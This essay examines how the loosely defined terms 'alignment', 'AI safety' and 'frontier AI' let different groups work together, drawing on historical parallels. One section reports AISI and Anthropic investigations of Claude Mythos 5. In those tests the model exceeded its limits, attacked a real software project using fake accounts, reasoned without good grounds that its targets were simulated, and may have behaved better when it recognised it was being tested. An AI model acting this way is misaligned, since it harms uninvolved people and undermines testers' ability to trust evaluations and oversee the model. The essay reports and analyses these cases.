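METR and Anthropic worked from the same document and argued about it in the same way, but they had much less of the evidence in common. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but did not change its conclusions.

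METR had much more access for its next assessment, on AI speeding up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Everyone else benefited less from the extra access. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its conclusions about the risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the people who saw everything were unsure what it meant.

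By Star's standards, this is the best example of joint work so far. The two organisations pass something between them that each can use, and they have a procedure for disagreeing. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also carried out a common exercise with four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to assess the risks from misaligned agents used inside the companies.

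METR and Anthropic differ less clearly in what they mean by "alignment". In a June progress report, METR (2026) asked "Would AI agents attempt harmful actions?" and plotted incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly exceeded its limits. Anthropic's risk report separates known misalignment from unknown, and pervasive misalignment from the kind that appears only in some contexts. The two reports define much the same worry in different ways, and both mainly fit the takeover avoidance reading. The two organisations have different interests, since Anthropic sells the models and METR doesn't, but their cooperation is little evidence about whether someone worried about takeover can work with someone worried about discrimination.

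### One incident, two accounts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and Anthropic, a company, are further apart as institutions. Their accounts of Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project show how they came to use the same word for the attack.

They didn't use that word at first. In August, AISI's *Incident Report* treated the attack mainly as a security incident. AISI had run its hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It blamed its own set-up as well as the model. In some runs, a badly configured prompt had made the agent believe it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits. Nobody was monitoring the runs live, and nobody had told the agent not to use the internet to deceive people. Anthropic also described the incident as a lesson about testing. In a statement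 reported in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it called for a conversation about "how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents".

In October, AISI and Anthropic turned to alignment, which AISI (2026) defined as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including whether it respects the limits it has been given. They analysed the same runs independently. Anthropic examined the record of the most serious run in detail, then the other eight in which Mythos 5 had gone beyond the exercise. AISI built simulated copies of the exercise and ran models in them.

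*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's finding that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. Models from other companies did similar things, though less markedly. Anthropic had noticed much the same fault in its own investigation of several incidents and called it "biased reasoning". Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The description is more credible because two organisations with different interests gave such similar accounts.

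The two organisations agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation was better training. The other was that the newer models were more aware of being tested, in which case the improvement might disappear in ordinary use. The organisations could state this disagreement clearly because they were comparing the same models on similar behaviour, but they had no agreed way to settle it.

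Järviniemi and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning suggests that it thought it was in a simulation. Two laboratories could follow this rule without agreeing on what the model believed. If other evaluators adopted it, they would share some of the standard method for assessing "alignment" that is mostly lacking now.

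Some of the cooperation after the incident didn't depend on the word. GitHub, which hosted the attacked project, helped AISI remove what the agent had left behind and notify the people it had contacted. To do this, GitHub only had to establish that the agent had broken the site's terms of service.

### Three diagnoses

The idea of a boundary object is one way to explain how these words work. Kirk and colleagues offer another by comparing "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier. One of Laclau's examples was "order". People living in chaos may all want order of any kind, and the group that promises it most convincingly gets to decide what it means. Kirk and colleagues add that an empty signifier lasts only while people can keep it abstract.

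Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, propose a third possibility, the counterfeit boundary object. They argue that groups sharing a genuine boundary object know that their readings differ, whereas groups sharing a counterfeit one each believe that the others read the word as they do. One of their examples is "learning". A model learns during training, when its weights change, but people go from this to saying that a deployed agent with fixed weights is learning from its conversations with them.

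Their idea was meant for terms borrowed from psychology, such as "memory" and "trust", which bring along assumptions about human minds. "Frontier AI" has no such origin, so the idea needs some adjustment to fit the terms discussed here. Star and Griesemer's definition also doesn't require people to know that they understand a term differently. A trapper who had never heard of Grinnell's theory could still supply useful specimens. A mistaken belief about what others mean is therefore harmful only if somebody relies on it.

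One observation would help to tell the three apart: what happens when somebody spells out a precise meaning?

| Diagnosis | What happens when somebody spells out a meaning |
|---|---|
| Boundary object | The groups carry on working together, each with its own version |
| Empty signifier | The groups fight over who may define the word, and some withdraw their support |
| Counterfeit boundary object | Somebody is surprised and reconsiders what they had agreed to or relied on |

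Whether groups that share the word "alignment" work together depends on which groups they are. AISI, Anthropic and METR have each published a fairly precise definition, and they kept working together. Among these evaluators the word is close to a boundary object, though their definitions are so similar that it may simply be a technical term.

AISI's August report also contains a good candidate for a counterfeit. AISI explained that it had previously been unclear whether testers needed to forbid such behaviour when they used "models with alignment training". The testers seem to have expected an aligned model to respect unstated limits, which Mythos 5 didn't do. AISI changed its procedures afterwards. This could also have been an ordinary mistake about a new model, since earlier models had given less reason to worry. Showing that the word itself misled anyone would require asking the testers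 what they had thought alignment training covered. Laclau's description best suits a mission statement that promises "aligned" AI, because such a promise doesn't require anyone to do anything in particular.

"AI safety" looks more like an empty signifier where safety and ethics researchers meet. It was already well known that "safety" had more than one meaning when the British government announced that its institute would not focus on bias. Yudkowsky and Nelson had already disagreed in public about who was changing the definition, the kind of fight Laclau would expect. However, each side's own idea of safety has content, and the International AI Safety Report shows that the two sides can at least contribute to the same report. If a safety team and an ethics team began to rely on each other's test results while keeping their own definitions, that would be good evidence that the term is not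 an empty signifier.

The result for "frontier AI" is the least dramatic. While its two readings, "advanced" and "dangerous", covered the same models, people who confused them had little chance to find out. When California set its compute threshold, companies and legislators argued about whom the law should cover, but developers didn't discover that they had been talking about different things. Within that law, the term now has one reading, which is closure in Pinch and Bijker's sense. Outside it, "frontier" is often just a label, and the four companies in METR's exercise could take part without deciding which reading they meant. Nobody outside the government can observe whether people discover such a difference under President Trump's June order, because its threshold is classified.

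## Did loosely defined terms help other sciences form?

Immunology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence itself have long enough histories to show how a loosely used term affects a field over decades. AISI, Anthropic and METR have not worked together for that long. In each of the three fields, groups with different aims gathered around such a term, and somebody later had to say what it meant.

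### The immune "self"

In the 1940s the people who studied immunity were asking different questions. Biochemists wanted to know how an animal could make antibodies against almost anything, even an artificial chemical. Peter Medawar's group wanted to know why the body rejects tissue grafts, a question that had become urgent during the war. Physicians wanted to prevent infections and understand allergies.

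In 1949 the Australian scientist Macfarlane Burnet and his colleague Frank Fenner offered an idea that all of them could use. They suggested that an animal learns before birth which molecules belong to its "self", and later tolerates those and attacks others. Ray Owen had already found that cattle twins that share a blood supply in the womb carry some of each other's blood cells. Medawar's group then showed that such twins accept grafts from each other.

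Burnet's clonal selection theory, from the late 1950s, made the idea of the immune "self" more exact. In this theory, each antibody-producing cell makes one kind of antibody, and when a foreign substance enters the body, the cells whose antibodies fit it multiply. Cells that would attack the body's own molecules die before birth, so the self is what the surviving cells cannot recognise. A biochemist could ask what produced that gap, a surgeon could think of the self as the tissue a patient would accept, and a physician could describe an autoimmune disease as an attack on it.

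In 1992 the historian Ilana Löwy used immunology to argue for "the strength of loose concepts". According to *Constructing childhood depression*, a study of psychiatrists that draws on her argument, loose concepts have a cognitive benefit, helping people from different scientific cultures produce new knowledge together, and a social one, helping groups form alliances and promote their own interests. Löwy also held that such concepts don't have to become better defined with time, whereas in Pinch and Bijker's history of the bicycle, the looseness was temporary.

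According to Arroyo Santos (2014), in *Identidad e individualidad como motores en la construcción de la inmunología*, Burnet was merging disciplines that disagreed about what counted as good biology, including whether to explain living things by their purposes or by their mechanisms. By talking about the self, he may have been able to negotiate what immunology would take from each. Defending the self sounds like a purpose, for example, while the selection of cells is a mechanism. Arroyo Santos calls the resulting unity artificial.

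It left open what makes something part of the self. If the answer is the animal's own genes, then the bacteria in its gut are foreign, yet a healthy animal tolerates them. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Immunology* (2016) describes several attempts to do better:

- Niels Jerne proposed in 1974 that antibodies also recognise one another. The immune system would then be a network that knows itself, and an intruder would disturb its balance.
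- Charles Janeway argued from 1989 that a foreign molecule isn't enough to start a full response. Other cells must also signal an infection, which they detect from patterns common to many microbes.
- Polly Matzinger argued in 1994 that the immune system responds to signs of danger, such as damaged tissue, whether or not anything foreign is present.
- Thomas Pradeu and Edgardo Carosella argued in 2006 that it responds to abrupt change. It tolerates whatever it meets continuously, including foreign bacteria.

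Despite these serious disagreements, immunologists still talk about self and nonself. *Self or nonself*, a 2025 review, gives a practical reason. Doctors who transplant organs still have to stop the patient's body from reacting to foreign tissue, and the old distinction describes that task well enough. But keeping the word has had a drawback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Biological Notion of Self and Non-self* finds that the word's different uses reflect divisions in a field "fractured into communities barely conversant with each other".

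The shared concept may also matter less to cooperation than Löwy's argument suggests. Fagan (2023), in *Immunology and Population Health*, observes that immunologists regularly work with clinicians who know almost none of their concepts. A typical project goes like this:

1. An immunologist spends years working out a mechanism in mice.
2. The immunologist picks out one molecule that may do the same job in people.
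3. Clinicians help to find patients in whom that molecule is altered, and collect data from them.

They can discuss the molecule without discussing the self. American institutions encourage such projects. Many immunology departments are in medical schools, much of the money comes from the National Institutes of Health, and regulators want laboratory evidence of how a new drug works before they allow clinical trials. Fagan is describing a mature field, so Löwy could still be right about how immunology formed. But with these arrangements, immunologists and clinicians could probably keep working together even if they stopped saying "self".

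### Nanotechnology and its originator

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the word "nanotechnology" famous in the mid-1980s, although a Japanese engineer, Norio Taniguchi, had used it in 1974 for very precise machining. Drexler meant something specific by it. In his published letters to the chemist Richard Smalley (Drexler and Smalley), he described capabilities based on "molecular assemblers", proposed devices that would guide chemical reactions by positioning molecules with atomic precision. He had also warned that machines able to copy themselves might get out of control.

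Futurists and government officials at first widened nanotechnology to attract money and attention. The US National Science Foundation's first nanoscale research programme, in 1991, had about $6 million. By 2001 the new National Nanotechnology Initiative had more than $400 million a year. It defined nanotechnology mainly by size, as work with matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Under this definition, a chemist who made tiny particles for a coating worked in the same field as Drexler, and could apply for the money without believing in the molecular assemblers he had proposed.

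The money drew in entrepreneurs, service providers and scientists who had not used the word "nano" before. There were so many newcomers that they threatened the standing of the people who had built up the field, and the futurists and officials began to narrow the term again. Supporters used "nano" for a vast range of revolutionary research when they made promises, but described the same technologies as not so revolutionary when asked about risks.

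The broad definition hid a disagreement about what the public was paying for. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that when lawmakers discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential, they had Drexler's molecular manufacturing in mind, not "stain-free nano-pants". If so, "nanotechnology" was a counterfeit boundary object between Congress and the laboratories. That would be hard to establish, because a politician could have voted for the money out of a general hope for new industries. A reader replying in The New Atlantis also objected to the story that chemists had hijacked a programme founded on Drexler's vision, calling it a "futurists' fable".

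Smalley forced a debate about the definition. He had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs, which are football-shaped carbon molecules, and had campaigned for the federal initiative. He argued that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control the atoms in a reaction, that the fingers would be too fat to fit, and that atoms would stick to them. In their exchange, which Chemical & Engineering News published in December 2003, Drexler replied that assemblers, like enzymes, neither have nor need such fingers (Drexler and Smalley, in *Drexler Smalley Debate*). Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which limits what they can build. He ended by accusing Drexler and his followers of frightening children with stories about self-replicating robots.

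Nobody had built an assembler, so no experiment could settle the matter. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, treat the exchange as a dispute about chemistry, but also about whose research counted as nanotechnology and who could speak for the field. The answer affected funding, legislation and public support.

Drexler lost that dispute. Two days after the magazine's issue date, President George W. Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. The law required a study of "molecular self-assembly", a process chemists already knew about in which molecules arrange themselves, but didn't mention Drexler's assemblers. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, complains that prominent scientists dismissed molecular manufacturing without finding a flaw in the analysis. It also reports that the National Research Council's later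 review of the initiative called for experiments towards molecular manufacturing, so his idea had not disappeared completely.

The scientists who took over the word "nanotechnology" didn't gain full control of it either. Granqvist and Laurila find that popular storytelling had made people receptive to nanotechnology before scientists adopted it. Scientists benefited from that interest, but because the concept already belonged to popular culture, they were open to outside intervention and found it harder to control what counted as part of the field.

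### "Artificial intelligence"

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Their proposal described the artificial intelligence problem as making a machine behave in ways "that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". What counted as intelligent therefore depended on who was judging. The proposed topics included language, networks of artificial neurons, self-improvement and creativity.

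John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" for practical reasons. According to Sanguinetti's *Why the Term 'Artificial Intelligence' Is Misleading*, McCarthy wanted a catchy label that would attract money and well-known experts. He also wanted to separate the subject from "automata studies" and from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things. He later admitted that he had hoped to avoid having to either accept Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, as a guru or argue with him.

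Some participants in the Dartmouth workshop thought McCarthy's term "artificial intelligence" was flashy or even phony. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon preferred "complex information processing" and kept using that name for their own work. They came to the workshop with a program that could prove theorems in logic, which was more than most of the others had. They evidently didn't need McCarthy's label to do good research, although the wider field may have needed it to raise money.

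Some people working under the name "artificial intelligence" wanted to write rules for manipulating symbols, while others wanted networks that learned. They also disagreed about whether the aim was to understand the human mind or to build useful machines. The name didn't commit them to any of these positions, so the field could keep it when neural networks, long out of favour with many researchers, became the leading method decades later.

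In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill tried to define AI in a report to Britain's Science Research Council. He divided it into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and work on robots that was supposed to connect the two. Lighthill saw a future for the first two but little progress in the robot work, and he doubted that AI was a single field. British funders then cut their support for most AI research. Once the report had separated these parts, researchers could no longer use the promise of one to justify another.

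More recent attempts to define AI have caused trouble for officials. For example, some city employees did not think that automated licence plate readers or software that compares police photographs counted as AI, so they might not have known that a law on AI applied to them.

Stanford's long-running study of AI nevertheless concluded in 2016 that the lack of a precise definition "probably has helped the field to grow" (AI100's *Defining AI*). It attributes this to researchers following a rough sense of direction and an imperative to "get on with it". This is plausible, especially given the change of methods. But the passage doesn't compare AI with a field that had a strict definition, and it goes on to recommend a definition of its own. Faster computers and large sums of military money also contributed to the growth. Sanguinetti accepts that vagueness may once have helped but thinks it is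 now an obstacle, because people have to regulate a technology whose definition they can't agree on.

### When ecologists lost a measurement

Ecologists had a fairly exact meaning for "resilience". In the 1970s C. S. Holling used it for an ecosystem's ability to persist when disturbed. Researchers can try to measure this, for instance by checking whether nearby areas could supply new colonists if an area lost some of its species.

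The word then spread to economics, disaster planning and development policy, where people usually mean something good by it. In ecology, something bad can also be resilient, such as a lake that stays polluted despite efforts to clean it. In *Focusing the Meaning(s) of Resilience*, Brand and Jax (2007) sorted the definitions in use into ten types by how much each mixed description with value judgements. They granted that vagueness could help people communicate across disciplines, but warned that the concept's clarity and practical relevance were "critically in danger".

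Brand and Jax proposed that ecologists keep a strict, measurable concept of resilience while others use a looser one to work across disciplines. Lundgren (2020), in *The Grand Concepts of Environmental Studies*, reached a similar view after examining 172 articles on boundary objects. Lundgren suggests that very widespread concepts such as resilience can stay vague in general use, while people on a particular project agree on a more standard meaning. Lundgren also noticed that these "grand concepts" often played no part in participants' daily work.

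Brand and Jax warned of harm but did not measure it. Still, the case illustrates how a word can become more popular while becoming less useful to the scientists who first needed it, which was also the complaint about the dilution of "alignment".

### What went with growth and what went with a split

| Term | What people shared besides the word | What happened when somebody defined it |
|---|---|---|
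| Immune self | Laboratory animals, medical training and health funding | Rival theories multiplied, but the word and the field survived |
| Nanotechnology | Microscopes, laboratories and a federal budget | Officials and chemists pushed Drexler's meaning aside |
| Artificial intelligence | Computers, university laboratories and public money | British funding fell, but the name survived |
| Resilience | Broad aims, but often no common measure | Critics proposed separate strict and loose concepts |

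The three fields that grew all had money, places to train students, and equipment that people could use without agreeing on theory. Two scientists could examine the same surface with the same microscope even if only one of them believed in assemblers. Similarly, at the Berkeley museum, the collectors' labels mattered as much as the shared interest in California. Because all three fields had this other support, the effect of the loose word is hard to isolate. British researchers called their subject AI both before and after Lighthill's report but had far less to spend afterwards, so funding did not depend only on the word.

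Disagreement alone didn't cause a split. Matzinger could deny that the immune system's main job was to tell self from nonself and still be an immunologist, because funders paid for work on diseases whether or not the researchers accepted Burnet's theory. Immunologists could also do experiments that bore on the rival theories. In nanotechnology, the definition affected who could claim the money and who had to answer for the frightening predictions, and there was no assembler to test. The best explanation these cases offer for why Drexler ended up outside his field while Matzinger did not is that nanotechnology's definition decided who belonged and no available experiment could settle the dispute. But two people are a small basis for a rule.

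The sample also favours fields that succeeded. Löwy could study how a loose concept helped immunology because the field had survived, along with its journals and archives. Suppose 100 new fields started with loose names and ten survived, while 100 others started with strict names and twenty survived. Someone who studied only the ten loosely named survivors would find that a loose name seemed to help each one, but would not see that strictly named fields survived twice as often.

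Cybernetics is a partial exception, because it left plenty of records. It was at least as broad as AI, it attracted engineers, biologists and social scientists, and its ideas spread widely. Yet few universities today have a department of cybernetics. Its breadth may have helped its ideas spread but made it harder to hold together as a discipline. Or cybernetics may have lost the competition for money and students to fields like McCarthy's. A better test would collect new terms from old grant applications, regardless of which ones lasted, and trace what happened to each.

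## Should the terms be fixed, qualified, replaced or left loose?

Brand and Jax proposed separate strict and loose concepts of resilience. No one has proposed the same for AI terms, but there are other proposals. Some people want standard definitions. Others would keep the terms but have speakers say exactly what they mean by them, and others would replace them with new ones. There is also a case for leaving the terms loose.

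### Fixing the terms

In their 2026 agenda for AI security, Gekker and colleagues call for a standard taxonomy that would also cover AI safety, alignment and control. They point out that "control", like "alignment", has more than one meaning, and can refer to the whole problem of steering AI or to a particular set of guardrails for AGI. They argue that without a common language, funders, researchers and policymakers may work separately and miss chances to collaborate. For example, a funder with money for "control" might never hear from a team that calls the same work "security".

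Gekker and colleagues suggest a glossary that records rival definitions side by side, surveys of how people use the terms, and workshops where different communities write down what they agree and disagree about. The result would be more like a dictionary than a ruling on what each word means. They warn against standardising too early, and accept that some disputes over words reflect real disagreements that no definition will remove. They don't describe any collaboration that failed over a word, and the main attraction of a taxonomy is that it would take few resources.

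A dictionary of such terms would be long. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review by Maas, found 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI alone. Some define it by its form, others by how developers might build it, how it would change society or what dangerous things it could do. The review mostly leaves out terms for what AI ought to be, such as "aligned AI", so a full count would be higher.

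Maas doesn't try to choose the correct definition, because people who build AI, study its effects or regulate it need different things from a definition. This is the main difficulty with fixing a term's meaning for everyone. A definition that suits a laboratory may be useless to a regulator, and if the regulator adopts it anyway, companies' legal duties will depend on a definition unsuited to regulation.

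### Qualifying them

Jha and colleagues would keep the word "alignment" but make people say more when they use it. They give five recommendations:

1. Keep policy goals apart from research aims. Preventing "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence to AI, is a goal for society, and researchers who share it may want opposite things from a model. One might train a chatbot to challenge its users' false beliefs, while another might object that this gives the developer too much power over what people think.
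2. Acknowledge differences of method. Research on AI takeover is speculative, but so, to a lesser degree, are predictions of how a product will affect society.
3. Say what is being aligned and to what. Large conferences should also have separate tracks and reviewers for different kinds of alignment.
4. Use narrower terms. Someone who tests today's models because of a worry about takeover could call the subject "preference alignment", meaning that a model has something like preferences and that these are acceptable by a stated standard.
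5. Explain the differences to policymakers and the public, and describe other people's concerns fairly.

The best argument for qualifying the terms is that it lets people assess work whose purpose they don't share. A reader who thinks AI takeover is a fantasy can still ask whether an experiment shows that a model has preferences. Narrower terms can also stop people from applying the wrong remedy. Researchers found that face recognition software from IBM and others was racially biased, and more varied training data might correct that. But if the worry is that police will use the software against darker-skinned people, improving its accuracy could make things worse.

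In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the AI researcher David Krueger gives reasons to also specify how aligned a system is and how anybody knows. When a company says that its model is aligned, Krueger writes, it means that, to the company, the model seems aligned. He lists several such confusions, including the assumption that a tool which follows instructions could be trusted as an agent with "the keys to the kingdom", and observes that all of them make the situation look better than it is. Confusion about the word can also make the situation look worse. Someone who reads that a model has "misalignment-related" faults, and doesn't realise that these include hallucinated inputs, may be more alarmed than the evidence justifies.

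An author can qualify a term in a sentence or two. Using separate reviewers has a bigger drawback, because it could harden the division between communities. Jha and colleagues support separate reviewers by citing Roytburg and Miller as evidence that safety and ethics researchers mostly cite their own side, but that study measured co-authorship rather than citations. Even if the two groups have separate expertise, some papers need both. For example, a study of how a toxicity filter treats African American English would have to go to one set of reviewers or the other. Jha and colleagues are themselves cautious about this recommendation, and don't want their three readings of alignment to become fixed categories.

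### Replacing them

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *ARCHES*, wrote about "existential safety" instead of "AI safety". Later that year, Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* defined existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally significant as human extinction. "AI safety" would keep its everyday meaning, which includes the safety of self-driving cars. Critch conceded that "AI safety" might be useful for building coalitions, but did not want people to tell themselves or others that it always meant existential safety.

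Critch also wanted to separate existential safety from alignment, which usually concerns one person or institution and one AI system. A world with many people and many AI systems could go badly wrong even if each system did what its owner wanted. Critch therefore gave preference learning, a standard alignment topic, only 1 out of 10 for how much it helps existential safety, while fairness got 6 and accountability got 8. The scores were "entirely subjective", but they show that a new name can change who seems to belong in a field.

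Critch chose terms partly for their "staying power", reasoning that a technical term keeps its meaning as it spreads if that meaning is close to the everyday one. Critch therefore expected the narrow sense of "alignment", getting an AI to do what a person or institution wants, to be fairly unlikely to drift. This was half right, since the narrow sense is now common in industry, but "thick", "collective" and "decolonial" alignment have appeared alongside it.

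The term "existential safety" is still in use, but it has not replaced "AI safety". It appears in the title of an academic book chapter, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline: A History of AI Existential Safety*. Krueger recalls in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that when the British institute was founded, Yarin Gal, one of its research directors, described himself as an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher. The distinction was evidently useful even to someone who did not work on existential safety. Yet Krueger finds that people are again using "AI safety" as shorthand for the existential kind. The longer name is accurate, but people who mostly discuss extinction with one another have little reason to keep saying "existential".

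Yudkowsky's replacement was "AI notkilleveryoneism". *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, a critical essay, describes it as an attempt to find a name that outsiders couldn't take over, after they had taken over "AI safety" and "AI alignment". The people it was meant to describe didn't adopt it. Christiano found it amusing and was sympathetic, but usually described the goal at greater length instead. The obvious joke keeps companies and governments from taking over the name, but also makes it hard to put on a grant application. The name also specifies a disaster that kills everyone, and some people who fear an AI takeover aren't confident that it would.

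The forum post *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes replacing "alignment" with two words. "Aimability" means getting an AI to do what its developer or user intends, whether good or bad, and "goalcraft" means choosing goals that lead to good outcomes. This distinction is nearly the same as Gabriel's between technical and normative questions, and people could already make it without new words.

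*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest, proposing to remove "AI" itself from debates as far as possible. The paper surveys what armies call AI, which includes GAMECHANGER, a US Department of Defense program that searches the department's policy documents, as well as programs that pick out targets or steer swarms of drones. An objection to a weapon that chooses whom to attack does not apply to a search tool, so the paper recommends naming the type of system, such as a large language model or a computer vision system.

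This advice works well for a search tool or a targeting system, but less well for general-purpose models. "Large language model" describes both the program that drafts an officer's emails and the one that attacked a real software project. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that one can rarely tell from the system alone whether a use of it is acceptable. They also still need a general word, and use "AI-enabled" for weapons and decision support throughout.

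### Leaving them loose

Few people argue for leaving the terms loose, and the best material for that position comes from writers who want something else. Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about a field's boundaries because they affect who counts as an expert, and they add that this effect is stronger once journals, funders and university departments have adopted those boundaries. They conclude that AI safety needs a better definition, but one could also conclude that it is too early to define it at all. If researchers had fixed the meaning of "alignment" in 2016, when people who used the term were concerned with very capable future systems, Alondra Nelson's questions about teenagers and companion chatbots would have fallen outside it, and she would have had to argue for changing the definition before discussing the chatbots.

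The Institute for Law & AI review adds that policy can work without precisely defined terms. Governments have environmental and energy policies even though people disagree about exactly what "the environment" and "energy" include.

The drawback of leaving a term undefined is that a grant panel or a company's product team still has to decide what counts, and outsiders may never learn what they decided.

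### One funding call, written four ways

Suppose a foundation announces: "We invite proposals for alignment research that will make advanced AI systems more aligned." Under each proposal, the call might read:

- **Fixed:** "We fund alignment research. Alignment means that an AI system reliably acts as its developer intends."
- **Qualified:** "We fund two kinds of alignment research. Strand 1 is about keeping AI agents within the limits that their operators set. Strand 2 is about bringing companion chatbots into line with the wellbeing of teenage users. A separate panel will judge each strand."
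- **Replaced:** "We fund research on AI existential safety, which means preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable disaster."
- **Loose:** the original call, unchanged.

Four people see the announcement:

| Applicant's project | Fixed | Qualified | Replaced | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a medical chatbot from inventing references | Eligible | Excluded | Excluded | May apply |
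| Study teenagers' attachment to chatbots that work as designed | Excluded | Strand 2 | Excluded | May apply |
| Test whether AI agents secretly exceed their limits | Eligible | Strand 1 | Eligible | May apply |
| Work out who is accountable when many companies' agents cause a disaster together | Excluded | Excluded | Eligible | May apply |

The researcher who tests AI agents can apply to every call, but the wording affects who else would do that work. Someone with the same skills who thinks talk of extinction is silly might apply for Strand 1 and ignore the call for existential safety. The accountability researcher fits only the existential safety call, because the disaster could happen even if every agent did what its developer intended.

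The loose call looks the most welcoming, and it may be the best choice for a foundation that doesn't yet know what it wants. But the foundation can't fund every proposal. If the panel is mostly worried about takeover, the engineer with the medical chatbot will spend weeks on a proposal that never had a chance. People who know the panel will guess what it wants, so the loose wording could favour insiders, the opposite of what its defenders hope for. The foundation could avoid much of this by keeping the broad title and publishing the criteria, as Christiano's call did.

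### Papers, funding calls, treaties and statutes

For a research paper, qualifying the term is clearly the best choice. It takes little effort and binds nobody else, and if the author's distinctions turn out to be poor, the next author can use better ones. A funding call more strongly affects what people work on, so it should be just as clear about what the money is for, while leaving some room for projects the funder hasn't thought of.

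A treaty may need loose words to get signed, and they do the least harm in the parts that state its purpose. The parts that restrict what a state can do need precise words, though these can leave gaps. The Institute for Law & AI review gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s, which aimed to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space and banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. A treaty that limited AI models by training compute could have a similar gap for distilled models.

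A statute that imposes duties can't leave its main term undefined for long. In many countries, courts give an undefined word its ordinary meaning, so a judge might give "frontier AI" a different meaning from the one researchers use. But a definition can go out of date. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" as one that could do 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials had to change the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective at keeping computing power from America's adversaries. A legislature that fixes a number for AI therefore needs a quick way to change it.

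Some statutes can avoid the disputed words. Williams and Winters (2025), writing for two American consumer and privacy groups, advise legislators in *Specific Terms for Specific Risks* to name a technology, a setting or a harm. A state can ban chatbots from practising therapy, or require companies to test automated decision systems for bias before selling them, without deciding what "AI safety" means. Williams and Winters argue that calling everything "AI" helps companies, because each bill then looks like a vote on technological progress in general.

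Their approach works best when legislators already know the harm. A law that requires developers to look for unknown dangers, as California's does, still needs a defined term like "frontier model".
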